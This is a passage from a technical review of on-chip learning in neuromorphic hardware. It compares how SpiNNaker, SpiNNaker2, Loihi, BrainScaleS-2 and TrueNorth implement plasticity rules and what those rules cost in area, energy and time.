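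| 40 ms | Input spike | Fetches the row, adds 6.23 for the output spike that followed the first input, subtracts 2.29 for the new input, applies the result and writes it back | 53.94 |

For 25 ms, the external memory holds a weight of 50, although the exact rule would already have raised it to 56.23. This doesn't affect the network, because a synapse acts on its neuron only when an input spike arrives. But a researcher who stopped the run at 30 ms and read out the weights would get the outdated value.

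The weights are also much more precise than on Loihi or BrainScaleS-2. The software stores them as 16-bit numbers and chooses their scale to suit the network. In an example from Rhodes and colleagues, weights can range from 0 to almost 128 in steps of 1/512. On that scale, the core would store the final weight as 53.9375, within about 0.001 of the exact value.

Deferring the changes has a serious weakness because the list of output spikes has a fixed length. If a neuron fires often while one of its inputs stays silent, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. These are the output spikes that came soonest after the last input spike, so STDP gives them the most weight. In the example, enough further output spikes before 40 ms would erase the one at 15 ms, and with it the whole increase of 6.23. Knight and Furber estimate from recorded firing rates that a list of ten spikes is long enough in over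 90% of cases. For the rest, they introduced a "flush" message, a specially marked packet that a neuron sends when it has been silent for too long. The receiving cores then bring its synapses up to date without applying a spike. With ten entries and a maximum firing rate of 50 spikes per second, the message would go out after 200 ms of silence.

Learning also takes much more processor time. SpiNNaker's designers sized the machine assuming that processing one spike at one synapse would take about 20 instructions. Knight and Furber measured 21 clock cycles for a static synapse, close to that assumption, but 131 for one with STDP, plus 31 for each output spike in the list. If the two neurons fire at similar rates, the list has about one new entry per input spike, so the total is 162 cycles, nearly eight times the static figure.

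This limits the size of the network. A neuron with 8,000 inputs that each fire three times a second receives 24,000 spikes a second. Knight and Furber estimate that a core can simulate about 290 such neurons if their synapses are static, but only 49 if the synapses follow STDP.

### Static rows, plastic rows and compiled rules

In the sPyNNaker software, a user describes the network in a Python script and connects groups of neurons through projections. The synapses in a projection are either all static or all plastic, as are the synapses in each row.

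A static synapse occupies one 32-bit word. Half of it holds the weight, and the rest encodes the receiving neuron, the delay and whether the synapse excites or inhibits, leaving three bits unused. The core reads a row of these words, applies the weights and discards its copy.

The software splits the information for a plastic synapse into two blocks. One holds the weights and the record of the input neuron's spikes, which change during the run, and the other holds the receiving neurons, delays and synapse types, which stay fixed. The core needs both blocks to apply a spike but writes only the first back to external memory, which saves time because the chip writes to that memory more slowly than it reads from it. If a learning rule needs other values for each synapse besides the weight, such as an eligibility trace, it can add them as further 16-bit values.

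The learning rule is a small set of C functions. In Knight and Furber's version, one function changes the weight for an earlier output spike, another changes it for the new input spike, and two more update the records of the two neurons. The loop that fetches a row and goes through its synapses stays the same whichever rule the user chooses. A header file names the chosen rule and neuron model, and a compiler combines them with a small operating system into one program. The host loads this program into the core's instruction memory.

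Unlike Loihi's microcode, a SpiNNaker learning rule can contain any calculation that can be written in C, including divisions, loops and conditions, as long as the whole program fits into 32 KB. If the host loads a program without the learning functions, the weights stay fixed.

### Giving learning its own cores

With the deferred method, one core has to simulate neurons and update their synapses in the same millisecond. Galluppi and colleagues split these jobs between two cores on the same chip. One core runs the neurons and applies incoming spikes as if all synapses were static. Every 128 ms, the other works through the table of synapses and changes the weights, using a record of all the spikes in the previous 128 ms. No spikes get lost, and a sudden burst of activity doesn't delay the neurons.

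The trade-off is coarser timing. All three spikes in the running example would fall into the same period, so the input spike at 40 ms would still act with a weight of 50. The record also sorts spikes into 2 ms bins, so the 5 ms interval would count as 4 ms and the 25 ms interval as 26 ms. The final weight would then be 54.37 instead of 53.94.

Galluppi and colleagues used the framework for three different rules: STDP, a rule based only on firing rates, and one that also depends on the receiving neuron's membrane potential. The last two would be awkward to implement with the deferred method because they need information that isn't available when the input spike arrives. The team reported close to 1.5 million synaptic events (single spikes arriving at single synapses) per second per core for all three rules. The original version of Jin and colleagues' method reached about 50,000 in an earlier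 test.

Knight and Furber object that this test was too easy. Its 195 input neurons were densely connected, so the plasticity core had few rows to read, each with many synapses. Cortical connections are sparse. If each neuron has 8,000 inputs and only a fifth of the possible connections exist, the table has 40,000 short rows. They estimate that a plasticity core could update about 9,100 of these rows in 128 ms, so each neuron core would need five plasticity cores. By that estimate, the framework would hardly outperform a single core that does everything. But they didn't run the test, and they were proposing a competing arrangement.

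Their own arrangement also separates neurons from synapses but keeps the deferred method. Several cores handle the synapses of one group of neurons, with the input neurons divided among them. In every time step, each synapse core adds up the input for each neuron and writes the totals to external memory, where the neuron's core collects them. The rows stay long because no core has to handle fewer receiving neurons to save time. Each synapse core can also use its own learning rule.

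| Arrangement | Events per second per core, dense connections | Events per second per core, sparse connections |
|---|---|---|
| One core for neurons and learning | About 1 million | 289,000 |
| Neuron core plus plasticity core | About 1.5 million | 350,000 (estimate) |
| Neuron core plus several synapse cores | About 1.4 million | About 1.1 million |

The figures for dense connections come from different tests, so the small differences between them mean little. The advantage for sparse connections is more convincing. With ten synapse cores and one neuron core, Knight and Furber could simulate 512 neurons, or about 46 per core, with STDP at the connection density of the cortex. That was over four times as many as before, without any change to the chips.

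### A rule that needs logarithms

Manchester's most ambitious early test of learning used a rule called BCPNN (Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network). It treats learning as the estimation of probabilities. For each synapse, the rule estimates how often the input neuron is active (Pᵢ), how often the output neuron is active (Pⱼ) and how often both are active together (Pᵢⱼ). Leaving out a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero, the weight is

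w = g · log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ · Pⱼ))

where g is a scaling factor. Suppose each neuron is active 10% of the time. If they are independent, they will be active together 1% of the time, and the weight is 0. If they are active together 2% of the time, the weight is 0.69·g. If the figure is only 0.5%, the weight is −0.69·g, and the input neuron inhibits the output neuron. The rule also adjusts how easily each neuron fires, according to how active it has been.

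The probabilities come from several layers of traces, which a direct simulation would update at every synapse in every time step. *Reducing the computational footprint for real-time BCPNN learning* avoids this by calculating the traces' current values from their last values and the time that has passed, which is possible because all the traces follow known exponential curves between spikes. The program then needs to visit a synapse only when a spike arrives, as the deferred method requires.

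Knight, Tully and colleagues adapted this method to SpiNNaker in *Large-Scale Simulations of Plastic Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2016). The rule needs around ten exponentials and logarithms for every spike at every synapse, and each would take about 100 clock cycles to compute, so they looked up the values in precalculated tables. They also had to store the traces as 16-bit numbers, because the cores have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which can handle numbers of very different sizes. The results agreed well with a reference model while both neurons connected by a synapse were active. When a neuron fired rarely, its trace became too small for 16 bits and the learned weights drifted away from the reference.

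The network learned to activate groups of neurons in sequence. After 50 rounds of training, a brief stimulus to the first group made the network replay the rest of the sequence. The largest version had 20,000 neurons and 51 million plastic synapses, which Knight and colleagues describe as the largest plastic network on neuromorphic hardware at the time. It ran at half real-time speed. It also needed two training runs, because the network used two configurations of the learning rule and all the plastic synapses on a core had to use the same one.

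Knight and colleagues compared this with a Cray supercomputer running a similar network. To finish in the same 146 minutes, the Cray needed about 45 times as much power. They calculated this from the peak power of the processors and left out SpiNNaker's host computer and some of the Cray's other equipment. The comparison also understates SpiNNaker's speed, since SpiNNaker spent 84 of the 146 minutes moving weights to the host and back because the software couldn't turn learning off during a run. Without that step, the estimated advantage rises to 200 times.

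Knight and Furber later ran the same network with separate synapse cores. It ran in real time, twice the earlier speed, and learned with both configurations at once. This took 576 cores instead of 352, so part of the gain came from the extra hardware.

### SpiNNaker2

Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester developed the second-generation chip, SpiNNaker2, together. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) puts running software on small processors first among the chip's design principles, so learning rules remain programs. The main change for learning is that each core now has special circuits for operations that took many instructions on the old cores.

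| | SpiNNaker | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores per chip | 18 | 152 |
| Local memory per core | 96 KB | 128 KB |
| External memory per chip | 128 MB | Up to 8 GB |
| Floating-point arithmetic | In software | In hardware |
| One exponential | About 100 clock cycles | 7 to 22 clock cycles, depending on precision |
| Random numbers | In software | 32 random bits per clock cycle |
| Stochastic rounding | In software | 3 to 4 clock cycles |

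The exponential circuit also calculates logarithms, so BCPNN would no longer need tables for either. The circuit for stochastic rounding, a technique Loihi also uses, handles four numbers in parallel. Each core also has an accelerator for multiplying matrices, mainly to run conventional neural networks.

In *Efficient Reward-Based Structural Plasticity on a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2019), Yan, Kappel and colleagues used a prototype with only four cores to test how much such circuits help a demanding learning rule. The rule, reward-based synaptic sampling, keeps making small changes to the weights instead of settling on one best set, and the weights stay near values that bring a high reward most of the time.

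Each possible connection has a parameter θ. If θ is positive, the connection exists and has the weight exp(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is a constant. If θ falls to zero or below, the connection disappears, so the rule changes the wiring as well as the weights. In each time step, θ changes by

Δθ = β · G · Δt + √(2βT) · ΔW

where β is the learning rate and G is the direction that promises more reward while keeping the network sparse. ΔW is a random step, and the "temperature" T sets how large these random steps are. For example, a connection with θ = 0.10 might move up by 0.02 because of the reward and down by 0.15 at random. Its θ would then be −0.03, and it would disconnect. At a temperature of zero, the rule would only climb towards more reward and could get stuck at a mediocre solution.

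The random term makes this rule computationally demanding because every synapse needs a new random number in every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. The deferred method therefore can't reduce the work. Calculating the weight also requires an exponential. On the prototype, producing a random whole number took 35 clock cycles in software and one in hardware. The exponential circuit took six cycles, including the time to send it the input and read the result, and occupied about 2% of the core's area.

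With these circuits and further optimisation of the program, each plasticity update took half as long. Yan and colleagues also fitted the whole model into the cores' local memory, which let them switch off the external memory. Together, the changes reduced energy use by 62% compared with a version that used external memory and no accelerators. Only networks small enough for local memory can get the part of this saving that comes from switching off external memory. The network learned a task in which its own actions affected the reward, and Yan and colleagues believed its synapse model was the most complex yet run on SpiNNaker.

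The finished chip is much larger than the prototype. Scholze and colleagues report that it can simulate over 150,000 neurons and process more than 1.8 billion synaptic events per second with a time step of 1 ms. Knight and Furber reached about 100 million events per second on a first-generation chip with static synapses, although the tests differed. The new figure isn't a reliable guide to learning speed, because plastic synapses took much longer to process on the old chip.

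SpiNNaker2 can form machines of up to 10 million cores. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes the full machine, then still planned, as 70,000 chips in ten server racks. Scholze and colleagues (2026) also give 10 million cores as the design's upper limit, but their main performance figures are for a single chip.

### What it costs to be able to try any rule

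The Manchester group argues for implementing learning in software because nobody yet knows which learning rule is right, and SpiNNaker's history supports this argument. The first chip has run timing-based, rate-based and probabilistic rules. Its programmers also reorganised the learning process several times, increasing the speed of STDP from tens of thousands of events per second on each core to more than a million. SpiNNaker's users can choose learning rules freely for on-chip learning as well as offline training, while TrueNorth's users can do so only for offline training.

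The deferred method works only for rules that let the core calculate a synapse's new state from its old state, the time since the last input spike and information about neurons on the same core. Other rules need a different arrangement, such as plasticity cores or a network that fits into local memory. A complicated rule also takes longer to compute, so each core can simulate fewer neurons. In the BCPNN network, each core could simulate only 75 neurons, even at half speed and with 4,000 inputs per neuron instead of 8,000.

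Critics usually object that this flexibility wastes energy and time. A dedicated circuit can update a synapse in a few fixed steps, whereas a SpiNNaker core must fetch the weight from another chip, carry out more than a hundred instructions and send the weight back. Manchester's researchers don't dispute this. Knight and colleagues state that SpiNNaker needs more power than custom hardware for a network of the same size, and Knight and Furber think the difference could be many orders of magnitude. The comparison with the Cray doesn't answer the objection, because critics are comparing SpiNNaker with dedicated circuits.

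More efficient circuits often can't run the learning rule. Yan and colleagues point out that researchers with complex rules usually have to calculate the weights in software beforehand and then use them unchanged on neuromorphic hardware. For those rules, the realistic alternative to SpiNNaker is a chip that doesn't learn. Rhodes and colleagues add that experiments on SpiNNaker can guide the design of faster, less flexible chips, so a rule that proves useful may later run more efficiently on one of them.

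SpiNNaker2 is a compromise between these positions. Its designers built hardware for operations that many rules share, such as exponentials and random number generation, and left the rules themselves in software. In the prototype, this made a difficult rule run about twice as fast. The gain is useful for the small chip area it requires, but far too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude with custom circuits.

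## What on-chip learning costs and what it gains

The designers of the four chips disagree first about whether on-chip learning is worth the resources it takes. Learning uses silicon, memory, energy and time that a chip without it can use to run larger or faster networks. Even comparing IBM's two 2011 cores, one with learning circuits and one without, doesn't isolate the resources that learning takes, and most other published figures come from chips that have less in common.

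### Silicon and memory

*MorphIC* (2019) describes a small digital chip of the same name that learns by one fixed rule. The paper compares the number of synapses per square millimetre on several chips, both as built and after scaling to the same 65 nm process.

| Chip | On-chip learning | Bits per weight | Synapses per mm², as built | Synapses per mm², scaled to 65 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's learning core (2011) | Fixed form of STDP | 1 | 80,000 | 38,300 |
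| TrueNorth | None | 1 | 674,000 | 125,000 |
| Loihi | Programmable | 1 to 9 | 282,000 to 2.5 million | 21,000 to 190,000 |
| MorphIC | One fixed rule | 1 | 738,000 | 738,000 |

MorphIC has on-chip learning and is still denser in synapses than TrueNorth, which has none, even without scaling for MorphIC's much older process. The comparison with IBM's learning core does seem to support leaving learning out, since TrueNorth fits over three times as many synapses into the same scaled area.

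ODIN, the small research chip with a plasticity switch in every synapse, offers a closer comparison because it uses a 28 nm process, as TrueNorth does. *A 0.086-mm² 12.7-pJ/SOP 64k-Synapse 256-Neuron Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor* (2018) reports that it fits 256 neurons and 64K synapses into 0.086 mm². A TrueNorth core has as many of each, and its share of the chip is 0.095 mm². That share includes part of the network that connects TrueNorth's 4,096 cores, which ODIN doesn't need, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a simple hardwired learning rule evidently needn't take much space.

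The area of Loihi's programmable learning engine is harder to estimate because the published figures are only for whole cores. SpiNNaker has no comparable density because its synapses are stored in a separate memory chip.

On-chip learning also needs extra memory. A tag can nearly double the storage for a weight on Loihi, each extra variable doubles it on SpiNNaker, and BrainScaleS-2 puts two analog stores in every synapse. In the object-recognition network that Hajizada and colleagues ran on Loihi 2, 384,000 learning-enabled synapses occupied 38 cores, or about 10,000 per core. Each synapse stored a weight, a delay and a tag. The software left about half of the synaptic memory in those cores empty, so the number of cores was partly a result of how it divides up a network.

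### Energy and time

Chip designers usually report the energy of a synaptic operation, meaning the processing of one spike at one synapse. *MorphIC* lists 26 picojoules (pJ) for TrueNorth and more than 23.6 pJ for Loihi, while *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* gives about 15 pJ for Loihi. These figures aren't comparable enough to rank the chips, because TrueNorth's total includes the chip's background power, while the 23.6 pJ for Loihi counts only the energy added by each further operation. The MorphIC chip itself uses 30 pJ by one method and 51 pJ by the other.

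The Loihi figure also comes from a simulation that leaves out the learning engine, so it doesn't show how much energy learning would add. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) warns that the field has no standard way to measure this energy, and that even figures of the same type include different parts of a chip. Its figure for ROLLS, an analog learning chip, includes changing the weight but not distributing the spike to other synapses.

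Comparing a chip with itself is more informative. *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* (Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, 2024) collects published results on the MNIST digits. In four cases, it lists the same chip both with learning on and with a trained network that only classifies. SPOON, in the last row, is another small digital research chip.

| Chip and learning method | Energy per image while learning | Energy per image, inference only | Ratio |
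|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi, backpropagation | 590 µJ | 2.5 µJ | 236 |
| Loihi, stochastic STDP | 553 µJ | 12.8 µJ | 43 |
| Loihi, STDP guided by errors | 8,400 µJ | 2,470 µJ | 3.4 |
| SPOON, random feedback of the target | 0.366 µJ | 0.313 µJ | 1.2 |

The ratios vary so widely because learning requires different amounts of extra work in each network. In Renner and colleagues' measurements (first row), switching off Loihi's learning engine in the trained network lowered the energy from 590 to 20 µJ per image, so they attribute most of the power consumption to the engine. Removing the neurons that only calculated errors lowered it further, to 2.5 µJ. SPOON's designers built the circuit around one learning method, and learning added only 17%. But SPOON was less accurate when it learned on the chip (95.3%) than when it used weights trained elsewhere (97.5%).

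The energy of a single weight update is harder to determine. Hajizada and colleagues estimate an average of about 20 pJ per operation on Loihi 2, where an operation either delivers a spike or evaluates the learning rule at one synapse. Their network evaluates the rule at about 474,000 synapses per image but needs to change at most 1,280. If every operation uses the average energy and all 1,280 synapses change, each useful change takes about 7,400 pJ, as much as 370 ordinary synaptic operations, because most of the energy goes to evaluating synapses that stay the same.

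A similar calculation for a BrainScaleS-2 prototype gives about 10,000 pJ per synapse updated. This is not directly comparable to the Loihi 2 figure, although the two are close, because the BrainScaleS-2 figure is based on the power of the whole chip and includes the simulation of a video game, while the Loihi 2 figure excludes idle power.

Learning also takes time. Renner and colleagues' network needs 1.5 ms per image while learning and 0.17 ms for inference alone. On SpiNNaker, each synaptic operation takes nearly eight times as many clock cycles with STDP as without it. These ratios again come from particular networks, and a rule that runs less often takes less time.

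### Learning objects from video on Loihi 2

The October 2026 version of Hajizada and colleagues' paper has the most complete measurement of what on-chip learning gains. Their network, CLP-SNN, is a spiking version of Continually Learning Prototypes (CLP), an algorithm named after the examples it stores, which are called prototypes. The network has to learn new objects one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Neural networks that train on a changing stream of data often forget in this way.

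The test uses OpenLORIS, a collection of video clips of household and office objects recorded for robotics research, grouped into 40 categories. EfficientNet-B0, a conventional neural network running on a graphics processor, first turns each frame into a list of 1,280 numbers that describe its visual features, and Loihi 2 receives only these lists. The network's weights were trained earlier on a large image collection and stay fixed throughout.

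For each frame, the chip predicts the category, a program on the host compares the prediction with the correct answer, and the network learns from the result before the next frame arrives. In the one-shot test, the network sees one clip of each category, containing up to 60 similar frames. In the 25-shot test, it sees 25 clips of each. It goes through the frames once, in their original order.

Loihi 2 finds the best match through a race between neurons. Each prototype neuron starts with a potential equal to the similarity between its stored example and the new input, and the potential then rises by the same amount in every time step. The most similar prototype reaches the threshold first, and its spike resets the others. In the one-shot test, the potential rises by 0.024 per step and the threshold works out at about 0.97. A prototype with a similarity of 0.90 would fire in step 4, and one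 with 0.80 in step 8. One with 0.70 would need 12 steps, but the network allows only 11. If no neuron has fired by then, the network treats the object as new and stores the input in an unused neuron.

Hajizada and colleagues compared CLP-SNN with methods running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. Replay keeps 800 past samples and trains on 50 of them alongside each new one so that the network doesn't forget. SLDA (streaming linear discriminant analysis) keeps an average for each category and a large shared table of how the features vary together. Times and energies are for one prediction and one learning step, excluding EfficientNet-B0 and data transfer.

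| Method | Processor | Accuracy, 1 shot | Accuracy, 25 shots | Time (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN | Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| CLP | Jetson CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 | 3.52 |
| CLP | Jetson GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 | 9.15 |
| Replay | Jetson GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 | 17.04 |
| Replay | Jetson CPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 5.35 | 47.47 |
| SLDA | Jetson GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 | 20.17 |
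| SLDA | Jetson CPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 5.74 | 55.04 |

With one shot, CLP-SNN is about as accurate as Replay and SLDA. With 25 shots, it stays within a percentage point of Replay but falls 6.2 points behind SLDA. It also forgets little, losing an average of 13 percentage points between its best and final accuracy on each category in the one-shot test, compared with 65 for a network that simply keeps training on new data. Part of each loss occurs because the task gets harder as the number of categories grows.

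### How much of the saving comes from the chip?

CLP-SNN uses 341 times less energy than Replay on the Jetson's GPU and takes 7.3 times less time. These ratios combine a change of algorithm with a change of processor. The runs of CLP on the Jetson make it possible to separate them:

| Change | Energy falls by a factor of | Time falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to CLP, both on the Jetson GPU | 1.9 | 1.7 |
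| CLP from the Jetson GPU to its CPU | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| CLP on the Jetson CPU to CLP-SNN on Loihi 2 | 70 | 1.6 |

Loihi 2 therefore accounts for most of the energy saving but only a small part of the gain in speed. The last step also changes more than the chip, because CLP-SNN uses 8-bit arithmetic and a simplified form of the algorithm. It is 3 points less accurate after 25 shots.

The factor of 70 also depends on idle power. The Jetson draws nearly 6 W when idle, compared with about 0.1 W for Loihi 2. Counting only the energy the learning step adds lowers the factor to about 30. The lower figure is more relevant for this application because the robot needs a processor like the Jetson anyway to run EfficientNet-B0.

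Including that network in the calculation shrinks the saving further. Its most efficient version takes 2.4 ms and 6.7 mJ per frame on the Jetson's GPU, excluding idle power. Running CLP on the same GPU brings the total to 3.8 ms and 7.9 mJ. Moving the learning step to Loihi 2 would cut the total time by about 28% and the energy by 15%, before counting the time and energy needed to send features between the processors. Compared with running CLP on the Jetson's CPU, Loihi 2 would save only about 6% of the energy. On-chip learning would save a much larger share of the total if the features were extracted more efficiently, perhaps on Loihi 2 itself.

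The test also favours Loihi 2 by requiring an update after every frame. A GPU then spends most of its time starting each small job, so replay takes only 1.5 times as long on the GPU as the simplest method in the comparison, even though it needs nearly 100 times as much arithmetic. Learning from frames in batches would use a GPU more efficiently, but a robot that must respond to a correction immediately can't wait for a batch.

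The 90.0% accuracy and the 0.05 mJ also come from networks of different sizes. Hajizada and colleagues measured time and energy on a network with room for 300 prototypes, but their emulation of the 25-shot test ended with about 1,300. A network of that size would need roughly six times as many operations per frame, partly because every prototype neuron connects to every other. Replay and SLDA use the same time and energy however many examples they have seen, so the advantage after 25 shots is probably smaller than the headline ratios.

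Hajizada and colleagues name four limitations. The network on the chip writes each prototype only once, the feature extractor can't adapt, thousands of prototypes would need more connections between them than the chip allows, and the method depends on Loihi 2's graded spikes. Writing each prototype only once doesn't itself reduce accuracy much. In emulation, a network that never adjusted its prototypes scored 92.8% after 25 shots, almost the same as CLP, but needed about twice as many prototypes. The chip's result is lower mainly because the researchers kept the network small by making it store new examples less readily.

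### Pong on BrainScaleS-2

On an analog chip, learning can also adapt a network to the peculiarities of the circuits that run it. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues tested this in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), using a BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses. The network learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to stay under a moving ball.

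The playing field has 32 columns. The column that contains the ball sends 20 spikes to all 32 neurons, and the neuron that fires most often decides which column the paddle moves towards. The PPU runs the game, works out the reward and changes the weights, so the host has nothing to do once the experiment has started. A perfect aim earns a reward of 1. Each column of error subtracts 0.3, and an error of more than three columns earns nothing. The weight change is

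Δw = β · (R − R̄) · A

where β is the learning rate, R is the reward, R̄ is the average of recent rewards for that ball position, and A is the synapse's measurement of how closely output spikes followed input spikes. For example, aiming two columns away from the ball earns 0.4. If the recent average is 0.1, the rule strengthens the synapses responsible. If the network has improved and the average is now 0.7, the same aim weakens them.

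After 50,000 rounds, which took 25 seconds, the paddle could catch the ball from 93% of the columns on average. Each round took 0.4 ms, including 0.18 ms for the weight changes and the game, and used 23 µJ. Simulating the same experiment on a desktop processor took 40 minutes, nearly 100 times as long, but about nine-tenths of that time went on learning code that Wunderlich and colleagues hadn't optimised. Simulating only the neurons took 4.3 ms per round, so the chip was still at least 10 times faster. The chip also used over 4,000 times less energy for a complete round than the processor used for the neurons alone, not counting the circuit board around the chip.

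The experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues showed that learning adapts the weights to differences between individual neurons. They trained a network on neurons that they hadn't calibrated individually, then froze its weights. The network could catch the ball from 85% of the columns. When they randomly reassigned its outputs to different physical neurons but kept the same weights, the figure fell to 47%. After another 50,000 rounds of learning, it recovered to 81%. Neurons that fired easily had ended up with lower weights for the wrong actions than neurons that were harder to excite.

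Learning didn't completely replace calibration. Networks that learned on uncalibrated neurons caught the ball from 80% of the columns, compared with 93% on calibrated ones. But random variation from one moment to the next was useful because it made the network try different actions. In simulation, a network without added noise never did better than chance.

This is a better argument for learning on an analog chip than the energy figure, because weights from an ordinary offline simulation wouldn't account for such differences. Chip-in-the-loop training could also compensate for them, but Wunderlich and colleagues didn't compare it with on-chip learning. In-the-loop training would require the host to read and rewrite the chip repeatedly, which would probably waste much of the chip's speed when each round of the experiment lasts 0.4 ms.

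### Smells, digits and gestures on the first Loihi

In a well-known demonstration of on-chip learning, *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Imam and Cleland, 2020) used Loihi to identify gases. The chip ran a network modelled on the part of the brain that first processes odours, using recordings of ten gases from 72 chemical sensors. The network learned each gas from a single sample and added neurons for every new gas, which protected the earlier memories. It could then identify samples corrupted with heavy noise.

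In *Limitations in odour recognition and generalization in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2024), Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker repeated parts of the study and reached a less favourable conclusion. The sensors' readings had drifted over time and the gases weren't presented in random order, so differences between recordings could have come from drift rather than from the gases. The test samples were also noisy copies of the training samples. The network had trouble with new recordings of a gas it had learned, and a simple lookup table solved the original task at least as well. The demonstration therefore showed that Loihi can store and restore patterns quickly, but not that it can recognise smells in practice.

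Renner and colleagues ran backpropagation on Loihi by adding neurons and connections that carry errors backwards through the network. A ring of 12 neurons passes a single spike round and round, and each neuron in the ring makes particular layers ready to fire for one time step. This brings the input activity and the error to the two sides of a synapse at the same moment. The learning engine then only has to apply

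Δw = (2r − 1) · 2 · x · y

where x and y are 1 if the sending and receiving neurons have just fired, and r is a signal shared by all synapses. The weight rises by 2 when r is 1 and falls by 2 when r is 0. The calculation that doesn't fit into Loihi's learning rule takes place in the network instead.

Renner and colleagues' network had 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and occupied 81 cores. After 60 passes through the MNIST training images, it averaged 95.7% accuracy. On a harder set of clothing images, it reached 79%, compared with 84.4% for a conventional network of the same size. Renner and colleagues also report using about a hundredth of a GPU's power when images arrive in small batches. To their knowledge, no one had previously run exact backpropagation entirely on a chip with a spiking network. But there is little reason to train on the chip when the training images are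 fixed, and TrueNorth had reached 99.42% on MNIST with offline training in 2015. Renner and colleagues acknowledge that learning new categories without repeating the whole training set remains unsolved in their system.

Offline and on-chip training can also work together. In *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing*, Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues used a method called meta-learning, simulating Loihi's learning rule on a GPU across many small tasks. After each simulated learning step, the software tested the network on new samples of the same task and adjusted its starting weights to make the next such step more effective. The researchers then moved the finished network to Loihi, where only its last layer continued to learn.

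Each test gave the network one sample from each of five new classes. On the chip, it recognised 93.3% of pairs of digits, 91.3% of pairs of sign-language letters and 97.1% of combinations of a gesture and the person making it. A standard method that compares samples directly, without prior training, scored 83.0%, 39.6% and 23.2%. This comparison shows the value of offline training more than that of on-chip learning. A fairer test would apply the same simple method to the features that the meta-trained network extracts.

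Learning one sample took 10 to 26 ms at a total power of about 16 mW. The paper gives an energy of 9 to 23 mJ per sample, but its figures for power and time imply only 0.17 to 0.40 mJ. It also reports that the network forgets earlier classes as it keeps learning, and that its accuracy drops sharply on tasks unlike those in the offline training, such as gestures filmed upside down.

### Loihi 2 as an inference chip

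Many researchers who have access to a learning engine don't use it. Renner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neuromorphic systems had relied almost entirely on off-chip training.

Some of the most ambitious projects on Loihi 2 have not needed on-chip learning. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the chip. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), Pierro, Abreu and colleagues ran networks with most of their connections removed and reported large savings in time and energy over a GPU. Both groups trained their networks offline.

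These projects support IBM's position by showing that event-driven operation and memory beside the computing circuits are valuable without learning, but they don't show that learning is useless. Learning goes unused partly because of software limits, which keep even CLP-SNN's full rule off the chip. Researchers also tend to choose benchmarks with fixed training data, on which a chip that learns has no advantage. Still, if a learning engine goes unused for years on most tasks, its users are paying for silicon that doesn't benefit them.

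### A test that could settle the question

A convincing comparison would need two versions of one chip, made in the same process, one with learning circuits and the other with more synapses in the same area. Both would run a task in which conditions change, such as recognising objects for a robot that moves between buildings. The version without learning circuits would receive new weights from a host. Researchers would compare the two at equal accuracy and count all the energy used, including by feature extraction, data transfer and the host.

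When CLP-SNN adds a prototype on Loihi 2, it copies the input, so a host could write the same 1,280 weights without any difficult calculation. Hajizada and colleagues compared Loihi 2 with a Jetson that runs the whole algorithm, but not with a Loihi 2 whose host writes the prototypes. Their measurements therefore can't separate the benefit of the learning engine from the benefit of running the rest of the network on Loihi 2.

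The answer would also depend on how often the device learns. If learning circuits add an energy E to every prediction, and each on-chip update saves an energy S compared with an update from outside, the circuits save energy overall when

(updates per prediction) > E / S

Suppose the learning circuits added 1 µJ to every prediction and each on-chip update saved 3.5 mJ, roughly the difference between CLP-SNN and CLP on the Jetson's CPU. The circuits would save energy overall if the device learned from more than one prediction in 3,500. If the host was already running and an update from outside used only 10 µJ more than one on the chip, the device would have to learn from more than one in ten. Published measurements give some idea of the saving per update (S) but not of the energy added to each prediction (E), because they show what a learning engine uses when it runs, not what a chip would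 save if its designers had left the engine out.

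## How learning is turned off on each chip, and what turns it on again

A Loihi chip running a network trained offline still contains 128 learning engines, one in each core. A SpiNNaker chip has no learning hardware, but its processors can run a learning rule once the host loads one. Learning can therefore be off in physically different ways, some much easier to reverse than others.

The same questions apply to each chip: what learning hardware remains, which stored item stops it from changing weights, who can rewrite that item, whether rewriting it requires a restart or a new program, and whether learning stays off after a power loss. Some answers come directly from papers and source code, while others are only implied by the chip's design.

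### TrueNorth

TrueNorth has no learning hardware to turn off, so on-chip learning would require a new chip and cannot be enabled by changing stored data. The host can load different crossbar bits and table entries, but the host calculates those changes. Even if it updated them after every image, the system as a whole would learn while the chip only ran the network.

TrueNorth keeps its weights in SRAM, a type of memory that loses its contents without power, so the host has to load them again after a power failure. Nothing the host loads can enable learning on TrueNorth, whereas on the other three chips the host could load a configuration or program that does.

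### Loihi's static synapses and empty rules

On Loihi, the learning engine, its microcode memory and the trace circuits all remain when learning is off. The way the user has declared the connection usually keeps them from changing a weight.

Intel's programming framework, Lava, has separate connection types for fixed and learning weights. A "Dense" connection has no learning rule, while a "LearningDense" connection takes a rule as one of its settings. Intel's tutorial on custom rules uses both in one small network. Two Dense connections with fixed weights of 250 feed test spikes to a pair of neurons, and the neurons are joined by a LearningDense connection whose weight starts at 50 and can change.

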